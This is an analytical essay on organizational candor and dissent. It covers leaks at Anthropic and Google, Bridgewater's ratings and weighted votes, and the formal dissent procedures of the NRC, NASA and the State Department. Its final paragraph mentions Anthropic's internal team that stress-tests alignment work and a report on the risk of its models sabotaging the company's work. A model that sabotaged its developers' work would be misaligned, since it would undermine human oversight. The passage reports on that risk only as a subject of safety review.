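Even when a warning reaches a leader, it may have lost most of its detail. Amodei told Patel he worries that, for some critical decision, someone will walk into his office with a half-page memo and he will have two minutes to choose between A and B. In that situation, whoever wrote the memo has already decided which doubts he will hear about.

Leaders can also gather written criticism from people who would never speak up in a meeting. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in an interview published by McDowell (2026) that she uploads the upward feedback from her direct reports to Claude, the company's AI model, and that its responses sometimes identify something she hasn't improved on in the past year. Comparing feedback across years can reveal a recurring complaint that she might have dismissed each time, but the feedback still comes only from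 people one level below her.

Summaries can also soften criticism. In 2024 CNBC reported that Google had started using AI to combine and rephrase employees' questions for its all-hands meetings, and that some staff thought this made hard questions milder. An executive who reads only the summary can't tell how critical the original questions were.

### Google's TGIF

Google's weekly TGIF meeting was the best-known open forum in the technology industry. For most of the company's first two decades, its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and later its chief executive Sundar Pichai, took questions from staff there. Google had about 5,700 employees at the end of 2005, slightly more than Anthropic had in September 2026, and the meeting stayed weekly for another fourteen years, so a company of that size can evidently sustain a weekly open forum.

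The meeting became harder to run as staff and leaders clashed over military contracts, sexual harassment and a censored search engine planned for China. In August 2018, during a TGIF about the search engine, a New York Times reporter posted remarks from the meeting on Twitter as it happened. From then on, anyone answering a question at TGIF had to consider that the public might read the answer within minutes.

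In November 2019 Pichai told Google staff that TGIF would become monthly and focus on products and business strategy, with separate meetings for workplace issues. He blamed a "coordinated effort" to share the conversations outside the company after every meeting. He also said only about 25% of staff watched in a given week, compared with 80% a decade earlier. Google had grown from about 20,000 people to more than 100,000 in that time, so the audience had risen from roughly 16,000 to more than 25,000.

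Leaks would have given leaders who were tired of hostile questions a convenient reason to cut the meeting back, and outsiders can't tell how much that motive mattered. But the two causes also reinforce each other. When leaders expect leaks, they answer carefully. Staff then have less reason to attend and more reason to take a grievance to a journalist, and the resulting leaks make leaders even more careful.

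### The leaked memo of March 2026

Heath (2026) wrote in *Dario's big leak* that Amodei's long messages to Anthropic employees almost never leak, and could find only two that had. One was a summer 2025 note about seeking investors in the Middle East. The other came two weeks after the Patel interview appeared.

On February 27, 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Amodei responded with a memo to staff, which Fortune (2026) reported was apparently sent over Slack to the whole company. The memo was 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Amodei called OpenAI's deal "80% safety theater", described OpenAI's employees as gullible, and accused the Trump administration of punishing Anthropic for a lack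 of political loyalty.

The memo became public the following Wednesday, when The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) covered it, while Anthropic was still trying to negotiate with the Pentagon and its investors were pressing for calm. The next day, Amodei apologized for the tone in a post that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) obtained. He wrote that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views", that it was six days old and out of date, and that Anthropic had not leaked it. According to Nolan's *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (2026), Amodei also confirmed that the government had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

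The apology left employees unsure what Amodei really thought. He had told Patel that he says what he really thinks inside the company and that public communication often has to be defensive. He may have written the memo in anger and sincerely reconsidered it, in which case his unfiltered posts are first drafts that staff shouldn't rely on too heavily. Or the apology itself may have been defensive. People who work closely with him may know which is right, but most employees could only guess.

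The leak was also a predictable result of growth. Suppose Amodei had written fifty long posts by then, for an average of 1,000 readers, and two had leaked. That is one leak for every 25,000 times an employee received a post. If employees leaked at the same rate in a company of 5,300, the chance of any given post leaking would rise from about 4% to about 19%. The fifty posts are a guess, and people are much more likely to leak something inflammatory or something they object to. But the chance of a leak rises with the number of readers even if new hires are as loyal as existing employees.

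Frank internal writing can also become public without a leak. In a 2022 memo, Amodei put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20 to 30 percent. The Washington Post found the memo in court records, according to Slashdot. An archive of internal debate helps new employees, but it may be just as useful to opposing lawyers. A company that worries about this will move its most sensitive arguments into calls and small meetings, where new employees can't follow them.

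Anthropic did not follow Google's example. The same Post article shows that Amodei was still posting long memos and giving his talk twice a month in November 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he has become more guarded in them. Staff may also have become more cautious about what they write. A researcher who would happily have argued with Amodei on Slack in January now has to consider that the reply could end up in a newspaper, and the company would not know if that researcher decided not to post.

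### Keeping the circle of trust

Amodei's approach depends on trusting the people who listen, so hiring matters a lot. Axios (2026) reports that every candidate has a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. This could help candor, since people who care less about their shares have less to lose by objecting, but it could also fill the company with people who agree. According to the Post, as quoted by Slashdot, one Anthropic hiring manager described the interview in a text message to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

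The screening may not have reassured Amodei. A source told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If he trusts them less, he has less reason to be unfiltered with them. Newer employees who hear of his doubts may think that raising an objection would add to those doubts.

Former employees told Nolan in November 2026 that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. The company's workforce had changed since its early days, when most staff came from the AI safety community. Several former employees said the founders had left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some people now question whether the culture can survive a stock market listing. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had sought to create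 a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. The spokesperson's reply responds to criticism of the company's mission but doesn't address whether employees who think the mission has slipped can say so and get a hearing.

Some former employees evidently doubt that the company welcomes bluntness from them, since those who spoke to the Post asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation. Investors have a different complaint. The Information reported that Dario Amodei has largely ignored advice from outside a tight inner circle, and gave the example of a director who suggested a campaign to improve AI's public image. Amodei refused because "the stakes here are more existential". Refusing a publicity campaign is a poor test of whether he listens to safety concerns, and many safety staff would have approved. But it is consistent with a leader who most easily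 hears the people he has known longest. The thousands of employees who joined later did not start with the co-founders' familiarity with one another. Daniela Amodei told McDowell that she and Dario had managed all five of their co-founders at OpenAI, and that the group already knew how to give one another feedback.

Leaders who stop trusting a large audience can choose to be candid only with a smaller one. Amodei did this at OpenAI. While the company still encouraged staff to share research openly, he made many of his team's Slack channels and much of its code private, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of The Information's profile. There can be excellent security reasons for such restrictions, and a lab that holds dangerous results needs some, but they also limit who can notice a problem. Vendrov, who once shared an office with everyone at Anthropic, now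 describes it as a massive organization "with many silos and secrets".

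## Companies that require candor, from Bridgewater to Netflix

Anthropic's leaders ask staff to be direct and otherwise rely mostly on trust. A few companies in other industries require employees to voice criticism, so keeping a doubt private breaks a rule. The strictest version is radical transparency, which requires that criticism, and often meeting recordings and ratings of people, be open to all staff. Ray Dalio built the best-known example at Bridgewater Associates, which he founded in 1975 and which became the world's largest hedge fund. GiveWell's two founders worked there.

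### Recordings, logs and live ratings

Dalio argues that people make bad decisions because they can't see their own weaknesses, and colleagues who can see them are too polite to mention them. A company where people criticize each other openly should make better decisions, if it also has a way to settle the arguments that follow.

In his written principles, reposted in *To Get The Cultural Right*, Dalio told staff to record almost all meetings and share the recordings with everyone relevant, except where the information was confidential. Trainers used some of the recordings in weekly management lessons, according to Business Insider's *Employees at the world's largest hedge fund rate each other*. An employee who missed a meeting could look up what the boss had said about their work, which made it harder to praise people to their faces and criticize them behind their backs.

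Bridgewater also kept an issue log. In *Principles* (2017), Dalio traces it to an employee who forgot to place a client's trade, a mistake that cost several hundred thousand dollars. Dalio kept the employee and told staff to log whatever went wrong, how serious it was and who was responsible. Staff got in trouble for hiding a mistake but not for logging one. This makes reporting the safer choice when an error will probably come out anyway, such as a misconfigured monitoring system at an AI lab, but it does much less to encourage people to report errors that nobody else would ever find.

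In 2017, all 1,500 Bridgewater employees were using an iPad app, the Dot Collector, to score one another from 1 to 10 on more than 100 attributes, as Business Insider's *Employees at the world's largest hedge fund use iPads* reported. Mark Bertolini, later a co-chief executive, said nothing at his first Bridgewater board meeting during a discussion of conflicts of interest. A colleague sent him a 4, with a message that he knew more about the subject than the rest of them put together and should open his mouth, according to The Profile's *Bridgewater Co-CEO Mark Bertolini on the Value of ‘Radical Transparency’*. Giving low scores for silence is a neat remedy for the voice bystander effect. But Bertolini also said that people get a score every time they speak, and a nervous recruit might respond by saying only what scores well.

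### Votes weighted by believability

Dalio settled arguments by giving some people's opinions more weight than others'. P2P Foundation's *Believability-Weighted Decision Making* quotes his definition of believable people as those who have repeatedly succeeded at the thing in question and can explain their reasoning. In his book, he asks for at least three successes. That is a low bar where luck matters. If success were a coin toss, about 190 of 1,500 employees would succeed three times in a row.

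To see how the weighting works, let *v*ᵢ be 1 if person *i* votes to delay a launch and 0 if they vote to go ahead, and let *w*ᵢ be that person's weight. The result is the weighted average

Σ*w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ.

Suppose five evaluators vote to delay a launch and two executives vote to go ahead. Each evaluator's vote has a weight of 1, and each executive's vote has a weight of 4. Five of the seven people (71%) want a delay, but they have only 5 of the 13 weighted votes (about 38%), so the launch goes ahead. If each executive's vote had a weight of 2, the evaluators would have 5 of 9 weighted votes (about 56%), and the launch would wait. The executives win if each of their votes has a weight above 2.5 and lose if it is below that.

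Track records could in principle determine the weights. In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for a yes-or-no question when voters err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A voter who is right with probability *p* should get a weight proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the evaluators are right 60% of the time, a weight of 4 suits executives who are right about 84% of the time, and a weight of 2 suits those who are right about 69% of the time. The tipping point between the two weights is about 73%.

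It takes a long record to tell such people apart. Even with 50 past decisions, the 95% margin of error on someone's success rate would be about 12 percentage points, and no executive has made 50 comparable decisions about launching dangerous AI models. Bridgewater could at least check its forecasts against market prices. In AI safety, a needless delay and a bad launch are also rarely equally bad. If a needless delay wastes two weeks and a bad launch could help someone build a weapon, a lab should be willing to delay even when far less than half the weighted vote favors it.

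Weighting votes by past success also penalizes newcomers. The only evaluator who has seen a safeguard fail may be a recent hire with no track record. In a lab where most people are new, a weighted vote would mostly reflect the opinions of the early staff.

In *The Fund* (2023), New York Times reporter Rob Copeland claims that Dalio disliked seeing other employees outscore him and that Bridgewater rigged the weighting system to keep him on top, as Business Insider (2023) reported. Copeland says this took more than two years to get right, after which Dalio's position no longer depended on how colleagues rated him. Dalio and Bridgewater reject the book as inaccurate. Dalio wrote in *Principles* that he never overruled a believability-weighted vote, but if Copeland is right, that restraint means little, because Dalio's own weight would have helped decide those votes.

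Believability weights can favor a founder even if nobody rigs them, because whoever chooses the attributes and decides what counts as success will tend to find that the most believable people share their outlook. Prendergast's "yes men" had to please a manager to get a good appraisal, and under this system a good appraisal would also give their votes more weight.

### Admirers, critics and the people who left

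The most sympathetic outside study is *An Everyone Culture* (2016), by the Harvard psychologists Robert Kegan and Lisa Lahey, which examines Bridgewater and two other companies. They argue that most employees do a second, unpaid job of hiding their weaknesses, and that a company can free up this effort by making it normal to work on weaknesses in public. But they chose companies that already fitted their theory and were doing well, so the study can show that some people thrive in such companies but not what proportion of recruits do.

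Business Insider reported that 30% of Bridgewater's employees left within their first two years, and attributed this to the demanding culture. Spread evenly, that is about 16% a year, and it is hard to tell whether this is unusual without figures for similar firms. The departures matter more for interpreting employees' testimony, because a researcher who interviews people with three years at the company misses nearly a third of those who joined, probably including many who liked it least.

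Copeland's book opens with Dalio repeatedly calling an employee an "idiot" until she ran from the room sobbing. He apparently knew she was pregnant. Dalio had the recording edited into a clip for future employees, according to The Economist's *Ray Dalio is a monster, suggests a new book*. Fortune (2023) reported that Bridgewater called the book a "false and misleading portrayal of our company, culture, and community". Bridgewater's recordings could probably settle some of these disputes, but outsiders can't watch them. If the episode happened as Copeland describes, the recording made it much worse for candor, because it also showed people who weren't in the room what might happen to them.

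According to Fortune (2016), Bridgewater also stopped sharing all upper-management debates with its entire staff after a dispute between Dalio and Greg Jensen, whom many saw as the likely successor, became public. Google's leaders similarly cut back their weekly meeting after its contents began to leak.

Bridgewater's returns don't show whether its regime of candor worked. Axios' *Crying staff, strippers, filthy poems* (2023) read Copeland's book as showing that Dalio's treatment of staff was in no way necessary for those returns. The firm's main fund made money in the crash of 2008, then disappointed investors for much of the 2010s under much the same culture. But the fund had also become huge, which makes it harder to trade without moving prices, so neither period shows the effect of candor alone.

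Dalio, Bridgewater's founder, gave up control in 2022, but the company's *Culture* still describes an "idea meritocracy" in which the best ideas win regardless of hierarchy. Bridgewater evidently thinks this approach can continue without him.

### Netflix, Intel, Amazon and Pixar

Other companies require criticism of plans and products without rating every colleague in real time.

| Company and practice | What people must do | Who criticizes whom | After the decision |
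|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, "farming for dissent" | Seek objections to one's own proposal, and voice disagreement with others' | Colleagues of any rank criticize the proposal | One named person decides, and the others help |
| Intel, "constructive confrontation" | Confront problems directly, using facts | Anyone may confront anyone | Those who lost the argument support the decision |
| Amazon, "disagree and commit" | Challenge decisions they think are wrong | Mainly staff challenging peers and superiors | Everyone commits fully |
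| Pixar, the Braintrust | Show unfinished films and give frank notes | Experienced filmmakers criticize the film | The director chooses which notes to use |

Roberto (2020) traces Netflix's practice to a failure. In 2011, shortly after a steep price rise, chief executive Reed Hastings decided to move the DVD-by-mail business into a separate service called Qwikster. Customers were furious, and Netflix abandoned the plan within a month. Hastings later learned that many managers had thought the plan was a mistake but kept quiet because he had so often been right. A promise not to punish critics would therefore not have helped much.

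*No Rules Rules* (2020), by Reed Hastings and Erin Meyer, describes how Netflix draws out objections. Someone with a big proposal circulates it in writing, and colleagues comment and may score it from −10 to 10. The scores rate the idea, not the person, and the decision-maker doesn't have to follow them. Someone with doubts who sees a colleague's −6 knows they aren't alone. But Netflix also asks managers whether they would fight to keep each employee and lets people go if the answer is no, which gives employees a reason to choose their objections carefully.

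Netflix now farms for dissent about its own culture memo. Over 12 months it invited every employee to comment on the latest version and received more than 1,500 comments, according to Netflix's *Sharing Our Latest Culture Memo*. Netflix had about 13,000 employees, so even if each comment came from a different person, only about one in nine took part. The New York Times' *Responsibility Over Freedom* (2024) described the result as more about how Netflix expects employees to behave than about what it wants to become. Inviting comments on a memo is worthwhile, but it is a much easier test of candor than hearing objections to a plan the chief executive strongly favors.

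At Intel, Andy Grove had new employees take classes in constructive confrontation, which meant attacking the problem, not the person. In *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996), Grove admits that Intel's leaders were slow to accept that Japanese competitors had beaten them in memory chips. Middle managers were already moving factory capacity to more profitable products when the leaders decided in 1985 to leave the memory business. Staff had been trained to argue about engineering problems, but they did not quickly persuade Intel's leaders that the strategy had failed.

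Amazon's leadership principles require people to challenge decisions respectfully, even when this is uncomfortable or exhausting, and then to commit wholly. In his 2016 letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos described doubting a show that Amazon's studio wanted to make, telling the team so, and letting them go ahead. In that case the boss had to commit despite his doubts, but more often the subordinate will have to.

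Disagreeing and then committing is a sensible rule for many strategic choices at an AI lab, because a company can't keep rearguing every decision. The rule could be dangerous when someone suspects a breach of a safety commitment. An evaluator who has lost that argument should still be free to report the suspected breach elsewhere. Even on strategy, a lab would do well to record what evidence would reopen a decision, so that people who bring such evidence don't look disloyal.

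Pixar reduced the pressure to agree by keeping formal power out of the discussion. Ed Catmull, its former president, writes in *Creativity, Inc.* (2014) that the Braintrust had no authority over directors. He also writes that he asked Steve Jobs, who owned most of the company, to stay away because Jobs's presence would make it harder for people to be candid. Directors could ignore every note, although Pixar's leaders sometimes replaced the director of a struggling film.

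Frankness about films didn't automatically spread to other subjects at Pixar. By 2013 the studio had about 1,200 people, and Catmull thought many had become reluctant to offer differing opinions, so he closed it for a day to let staff discuss its problems. John Lasseter, a leading member of the Braintrust, left in 2018 after complaints of unwanted touching. People who can criticize a director's film may still find it very hard to report a powerful colleague's conduct.

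Nearly all the evidence for these four practices comes from the people who ran them, and people write about the companies that succeed. Suppose 100 companies require candor, 100 don't, and five in each group become famous for unrelated reasons. Readers will find five memoirs crediting frank criticism for a company's success, and none from the 95 obscure companies that were equally frank.

### A curtain in a phone factory

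The evidence is better on whether watching people closely makes them more open, though it comes from factory work. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a huge phone factory in southern China. Managers could see clearly across its floors, hat colors showed everyone's role, and whiteboards displayed each line's output. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the assembly lines for about a month, and only three managers knew who they were.

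Their coworkers taught them faster ways of doing the work, then told them to stop whenever a manager came into view. One shortcut for applying bar codes was at least four times as fast as the official method. The clear view across the floor helped workers hide these shortcuts, because they could see managers coming. On one line, the worker who kept the whiteboard always wrote 240 units for the hour without checking the count. The suggestion boxes stayed empty. Workers said it was easier to hide an improvement than to explain it to managers, who would ask for data they didn't have.

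Bernstein had planned to follow this with an experiment in more transparency, but a worker told one of the undercover students that the line would be much more productive behind a curtain, so he tried that instead. For five months, curtains surrounded two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, while 28 other line-shifts worked in the open. Output behind the curtains rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, or about 11%, while output on the other lines stayed near 218. The gain is smaller, around 15 to 17 units, in estimates that allow for lasting differences between lines. Output also rose on the night shift, whose workers believed the curtains were there for the day shift, so the gain probably didn't come from workers feeling specially chosen.

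Workers said the curtain let them fix small problems, try out ideas before having to defend them and avoid interruptions. They also hid less from one another. The curtain hid how people worked, but managers could still see output electronically, and the line leader still called in engineers for serious faults.

Only two physical production lines had curtains, and Bernstein measured output, not whether bad news reached managers. A made-up count of 240 does little harm if the day's total is right, but inventing numbers at an AI lab could conceal a skipped safety test. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that recording everything makes people more candid. A lab could let evaluators argue over a half-finished analysis in private while keeping the raw logs and final results open to reviewers.

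Managers can also learn more by listening. Wu and Paluck (2022) ran an experiment with 1,752 Chinese factory workers in 65 groups. Half the groups held a weekly 20-minute meeting where workers were encouraged to talk and supervisors had to listen. Productivity rose in those groups too, so both privacy and being listened to can improve the work of people who know things their managers don't.

### From Bridgewater to GiveWell and AI safety

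Elie Hassenfeld got to know Holden Karnofsky while working at Bridgewater from 2004 to 2007, and the two left to found GiveWell. In the interview *What Does It Mean to Give Well?* (Klein, 2025), Hassenfeld said the hedge fund felt almost like an academic environment. As a recent graduate, he could tell one of the company's heads that he thought the man was wrong, and the man would listen. He said GiveWell took from Bridgewater the belief that good decisions require an accurate picture of the world and care not to fool oneself. He also said that Bridgewater put getting things right ahead of people's feelings, which didn't suit everyone.

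GiveWell extended openness to the public. In *Transparency, measurement, humility* (2007), it explained that it could always be wrong and so invited as many people as possible into the conversation. Within days, users of the discussion site MetaFilter caught Karnofsky promoting GiveWell there without saying who he was. GiveWell's board demoted and fined him, and the charity still describes the episode on its mistakes page, which is a little like Bridgewater's issue log but open to outsiders.

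Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and is now Coefficient Giving. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that truth-seeking came first there, even when disagreement was uncomfortable. Every grant write-up had to include the best argument against the grant. Staff were supposed to push back on their managers, but Karnofsky admitted that this was hard to promote and didn't always go as well as he would like. Open Philanthropy had about 20 people then, so even a small organization whose leader wants criticism may struggle to get it.

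Neither founder describes adopting Bridgewater's live ratings or weighted votes, and their own organizations seem gentler. Open Philanthropy's operating values asked everyone to regularly give positive feedback to colleagues, including those at other levels. Karnofsky also became less sure that public openness was worth the trouble. In *Challenges of Transparency* (2014), he explained why publishing the reasoning behind grants was harder than he had once assumed.

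They influenced AI safety largely through money and people. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board and has worked at Anthropic on the design of its RSP, according to Clearer Thinking. Helen Toner, another former OpenAI director, had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Her *Building Organizations* (2016) lists asking for feedback among the management lessons she learned there.

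Bridgewater's habits could have spread into the field through these careers, but the careers alone don't establish how far they spread. People who enjoy blunt argument may simply have sought each other out, and the rationalist community had its own reasons to value bluntness.

### What could work at five thousand people

Recording everything gets less useful as a company grows. If each of 5,300 employees spends ten hours a week in five-person meetings, the company records 10,600 hours a week, which would take one full-time listener about five years to hear. AI note-takers make such an archive searchable, and according to Investment Officer, they are now spreading a version of Bridgewater's recorded meetings across the investment industry. A new evaluator could use them to find an old warning, but a manager could just as easily use them to find everything a critic has said in meetings. At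 an AI lab, the archive would also be a valuable target for spies.

Live ratings are easy to collect from thousands of people but much harder to interpret when many raters barely know the person they are rating. Weighted votes have the further problem that most people in a fast-growing lab have no track record. Neither looks like a good way to judge warnings about rare disasters.

An issue log, a written case against each major proposal, and a small panel with no power over the person it advises should all scale better. Each needs only a few people who know the work, so a lab can have many small panels instead of one very large meeting. Netflix's written scores should also work at almost any size, as long as the proposer asks people who understand the plan rather than just whoever is free.

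Nobody has tested these practices by introducing them in some AI labs and not others, so this is a judgment about how they work. It also assumes that leaders will follow their own rules, and Bridgewater's retreat over the Jensen dispute suggests that rules are most likely to fail when they apply to leaders. A lab with an issue log could check whether it includes any of the chief executive's mistakes, and who logged them.

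## Assigned critics and formal rights to dissent

Netflix and Intel expect everyone to criticize. A lab could instead make criticism one person's job, or give every employee the right to put a disagreement on record and get an answer. An assigned critic is useful when nobody in the room has thought of an objection, and a right to dissent helps when someone has one but nobody with authority will deal with it. The evidence on assigned critics comes mostly from experiments with students, while the evidence on formal dissent comes from US government agencies that have had such procedures for decades.

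### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had small groups of business students work on a strategy case. Some groups looked for a consensus. In others, half the members proposed a plan and the other half either attacked it (devil's advocacy) or countered with a plan based on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). The groups with assigned opponents made better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again, and more likely to accept their group's decision.

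In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), groups that argued produced better recommendations than their members did individually, on average, but consensus groups did not. This suggests that talking until everyone agrees can waste what the best-informed person knows.

Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in 1990 and found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't (summarized in De Dreu and Weingart, 2003). This doesn't show whether an assigned critic is as good as someone who really disagrees.

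In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that supposedly came from other people. Two of these people favored low compensation, as the participant did. In some groups, another person argued for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their own position, while those who faced a sincere dissenter thought more widely.

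In a related experiment, a sincere dissenter led groups to more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who the group knew actually held the assigned view. Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that this is because you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

Listeners also have a good reason to discount an assigned critic. Suppose 20% of launch plans have a serious flaw, and a sincere reviewer objects to 60% of the flawed plans and 15% of the sound ones. After an objection, the chance of a flaw is

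0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5.

A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the fact that they objected leaves the chance at 20%, and only their arguments can change anyone's mind. A lab can get around this by asking its standing critic for a verdict as well as objections. An executive learns much more from "Here is the best case against launching, and I would launch anyway" than from the best case alone.

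In De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis, teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse. This may be because struggling teams have more to argue about, but the result is still a reason to assign a critic to particular decisions instead of encouraging argument about everything.

### Premortems

In a premortem, a technique the psychologist Gary Klein popularized in 2007, a team imagines that its plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, then reads out their reasons in turn. Someone who names an embarrassing flaw is doing the exercise well, so nobody has to play the critic. An evaluator who would never interrupt a launch meeting might write "the filter missed the prompts we tried on Tuesday".

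The evidence for the technique is thinner than its popularity suggests. Klein cited 1989 experiments by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But the experiments measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether those reasons were correct.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than criticizing it or listing its pros and cons did. That drop is useful if the plan deserved less confidence, but the study couldn't establish whether it did. A premortem takes about half an hour, so a lab doesn't need strong evidence to try one, but treating one as a safety review would be a mistake.

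### Three government procedures

Premortems and devil's advocates depend on a leader who wants criticism, but an employee with a formal right to dissent can object even when the leader doesn't want it.

| | Nuclear regulator's Differing Professional Opinion | NASA's formal dissent | State Department's Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees and contractors | People working on its programs and projects | Direct-hire staff who are US citizens |
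| Who decides | Usually the head of the office that took the position | Managers at the next level up | Nobody has to decide; the policy planning staff reply |
| When an answer is due | 135 business days until 2026, now 11 to 21 | Promptly, with no set number of days | Generally within 60 days |
| Appeal | Employees only | Yes, up to the head of NASA | None |
| Use | About 3 a year, 2010–2018 | Unclear | 5 to 10 a year on average |

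The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) compared such procedures in its 2020 report *Stifling Dissent*. It distinguished channels that only make leaders aware of a disagreement, such as the State Department's, from those that must settle it, such as NASA's and the nuclear regulator's. Channels that must settle a dispute take longer but are much more likely to lead to identifiable changes. Even so, POGO found few public cases in which any of the channels had changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration.

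#### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its formal dissent procedure in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island meltdown. Under the NRC (2023) directive, staff can use it only against a position the agency has already adopted, and normally only after talking to the managers involved. The filer describes the position, the alternative, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course. A program manager screens the objection and may try to settle it informally.

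If that fails, a panel of usually three people reviews the case. The filer can suggest members, and the panel normally includes one of them. It excludes, as far as possible, anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel must also seek the filer's agreement on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer an easier question than the one the filer asked.

The panel's report doesn't bind anyone. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing, though he or she may well have approved that document. The filer can then appeal to the NRC's top career official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Whatever the outcome, the filer has to do any work the decision requires. The agency keeps the file for 30 years and may publish it if the filer asks.

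For a long time the main weakness was slowness. POGO found that most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case where delay mattered. One of two emergency diesel generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona exploded during a test. The NRC let the owner run the reactor with only one generator for up to 21 days, and then for up to 62, and staff filed formal objections. If an objection had been filed on the first day and answered at the target of 135 business days, or 27 weeks, the answer would have come about four months after the 62 days ended.

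In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now ranks objections by safety importance, and reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the NRC's top career official, said the change would not make reviews less thorough. But the agency had piloted the faster approach only twice, both times on objections to drafts. Panels previously had 75 business days just to write their reports, so a complicated objection could easily get a shallower review.

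Even 11 business days is too long for an evaluator with a failed test five days before a launch. The NRC's procedure for drafts, called non-concurrence, is a better model because staff can object before the decision is final. Staff used it almost 15 times a year from 2010 to 2018. However, according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, an official could sign the document before the review was finished if there was a "compelling reason". Many executives at an AI lab would consider a launch date a compelling reason.

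#### NASA

NASA added its procedure after the Columbia accident in 2003. Under its project rules, someone who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or file a formal dissent. The two sides then write up the dispute together, including the facts they agree on and what each recommends. The joint write-up makes it hard for a manager to soften "the seal may fail" to "some concerns about the seal" when reporting to superiors. The next level of management decides and puts its reasons in writing, and the dissenter can appeal level by level up to the head of NASA.

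NASA also gives engineers and safety specialists their own chain of authority, separate from the managers responsible for budgets and schedules. A dissent can therefore reach senior people who don't have a launch date to meet.

In 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, formally recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the fuel tank, as it had on Columbia's last flight. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was too damaged to return. Discovery came back safely, though one flight can't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly. Griffin had heard the objections before he decided, whereas the officials who approved Challenger's launch had not heard about the engineers' warning.

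Scolese and O'Connor were among NASA's most senior people, so the case is weak evidence about dissent from an engineer five levels down. According to a 2013 comparison that Harrison used, NASA's only measure of how well the procedure worked was a set of questions in staff surveys.

#### The State Department

The State Department created the Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. It lets diplomats bypass ambassadors and bureau chiefs and send a message straight to the policy planning staff in the secretary of state's office. The channel works well for getting dissent to senior officials, but the recipients don't have to investigate the message or engage with its arguments. Several former employees told POGO that replies might only restate the existing policy.

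Some dissents have succeeded. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes argued that the department had divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan in a confusing way, and his message prompted leaders to reassess the division. Joseph Cassidy's challenge to US political strategy in Iraq is perhaps more typical. He heard informally, long afterwards, that his memo had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

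In early 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's travel ban. It leaked, and the White House press secretary said the signers should "either get with the program or they can go." Signing together gives each person some protection, but a leader can more easily treat a thousand signatures as a political revolt than as technical advice.

The channel still exists, and a State Department (2026) rule exempts its messages from the review required for employees' public statements. But users can't count on a public record of their messages. Staff of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, won a diplomats' award for a message sent through the channel, and one of them said the secretary of state had publicly denied that the message existed (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026).

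### Critics inside AI labs

Anthropic has a standing group of critics, its alignment stress-testing team. Evan Hubinger announced it in January 2024 and said its job was to look for ways the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, along with the team's critique. The team broadly accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but found weaknesses in the argument. Publishing the critique is valuable because it lets outsiders see what the team disputed. The team's members believe what they write, so they may avoid some of the problems of a devil's advocate, but they still work for the company whose reasoning they are checking.

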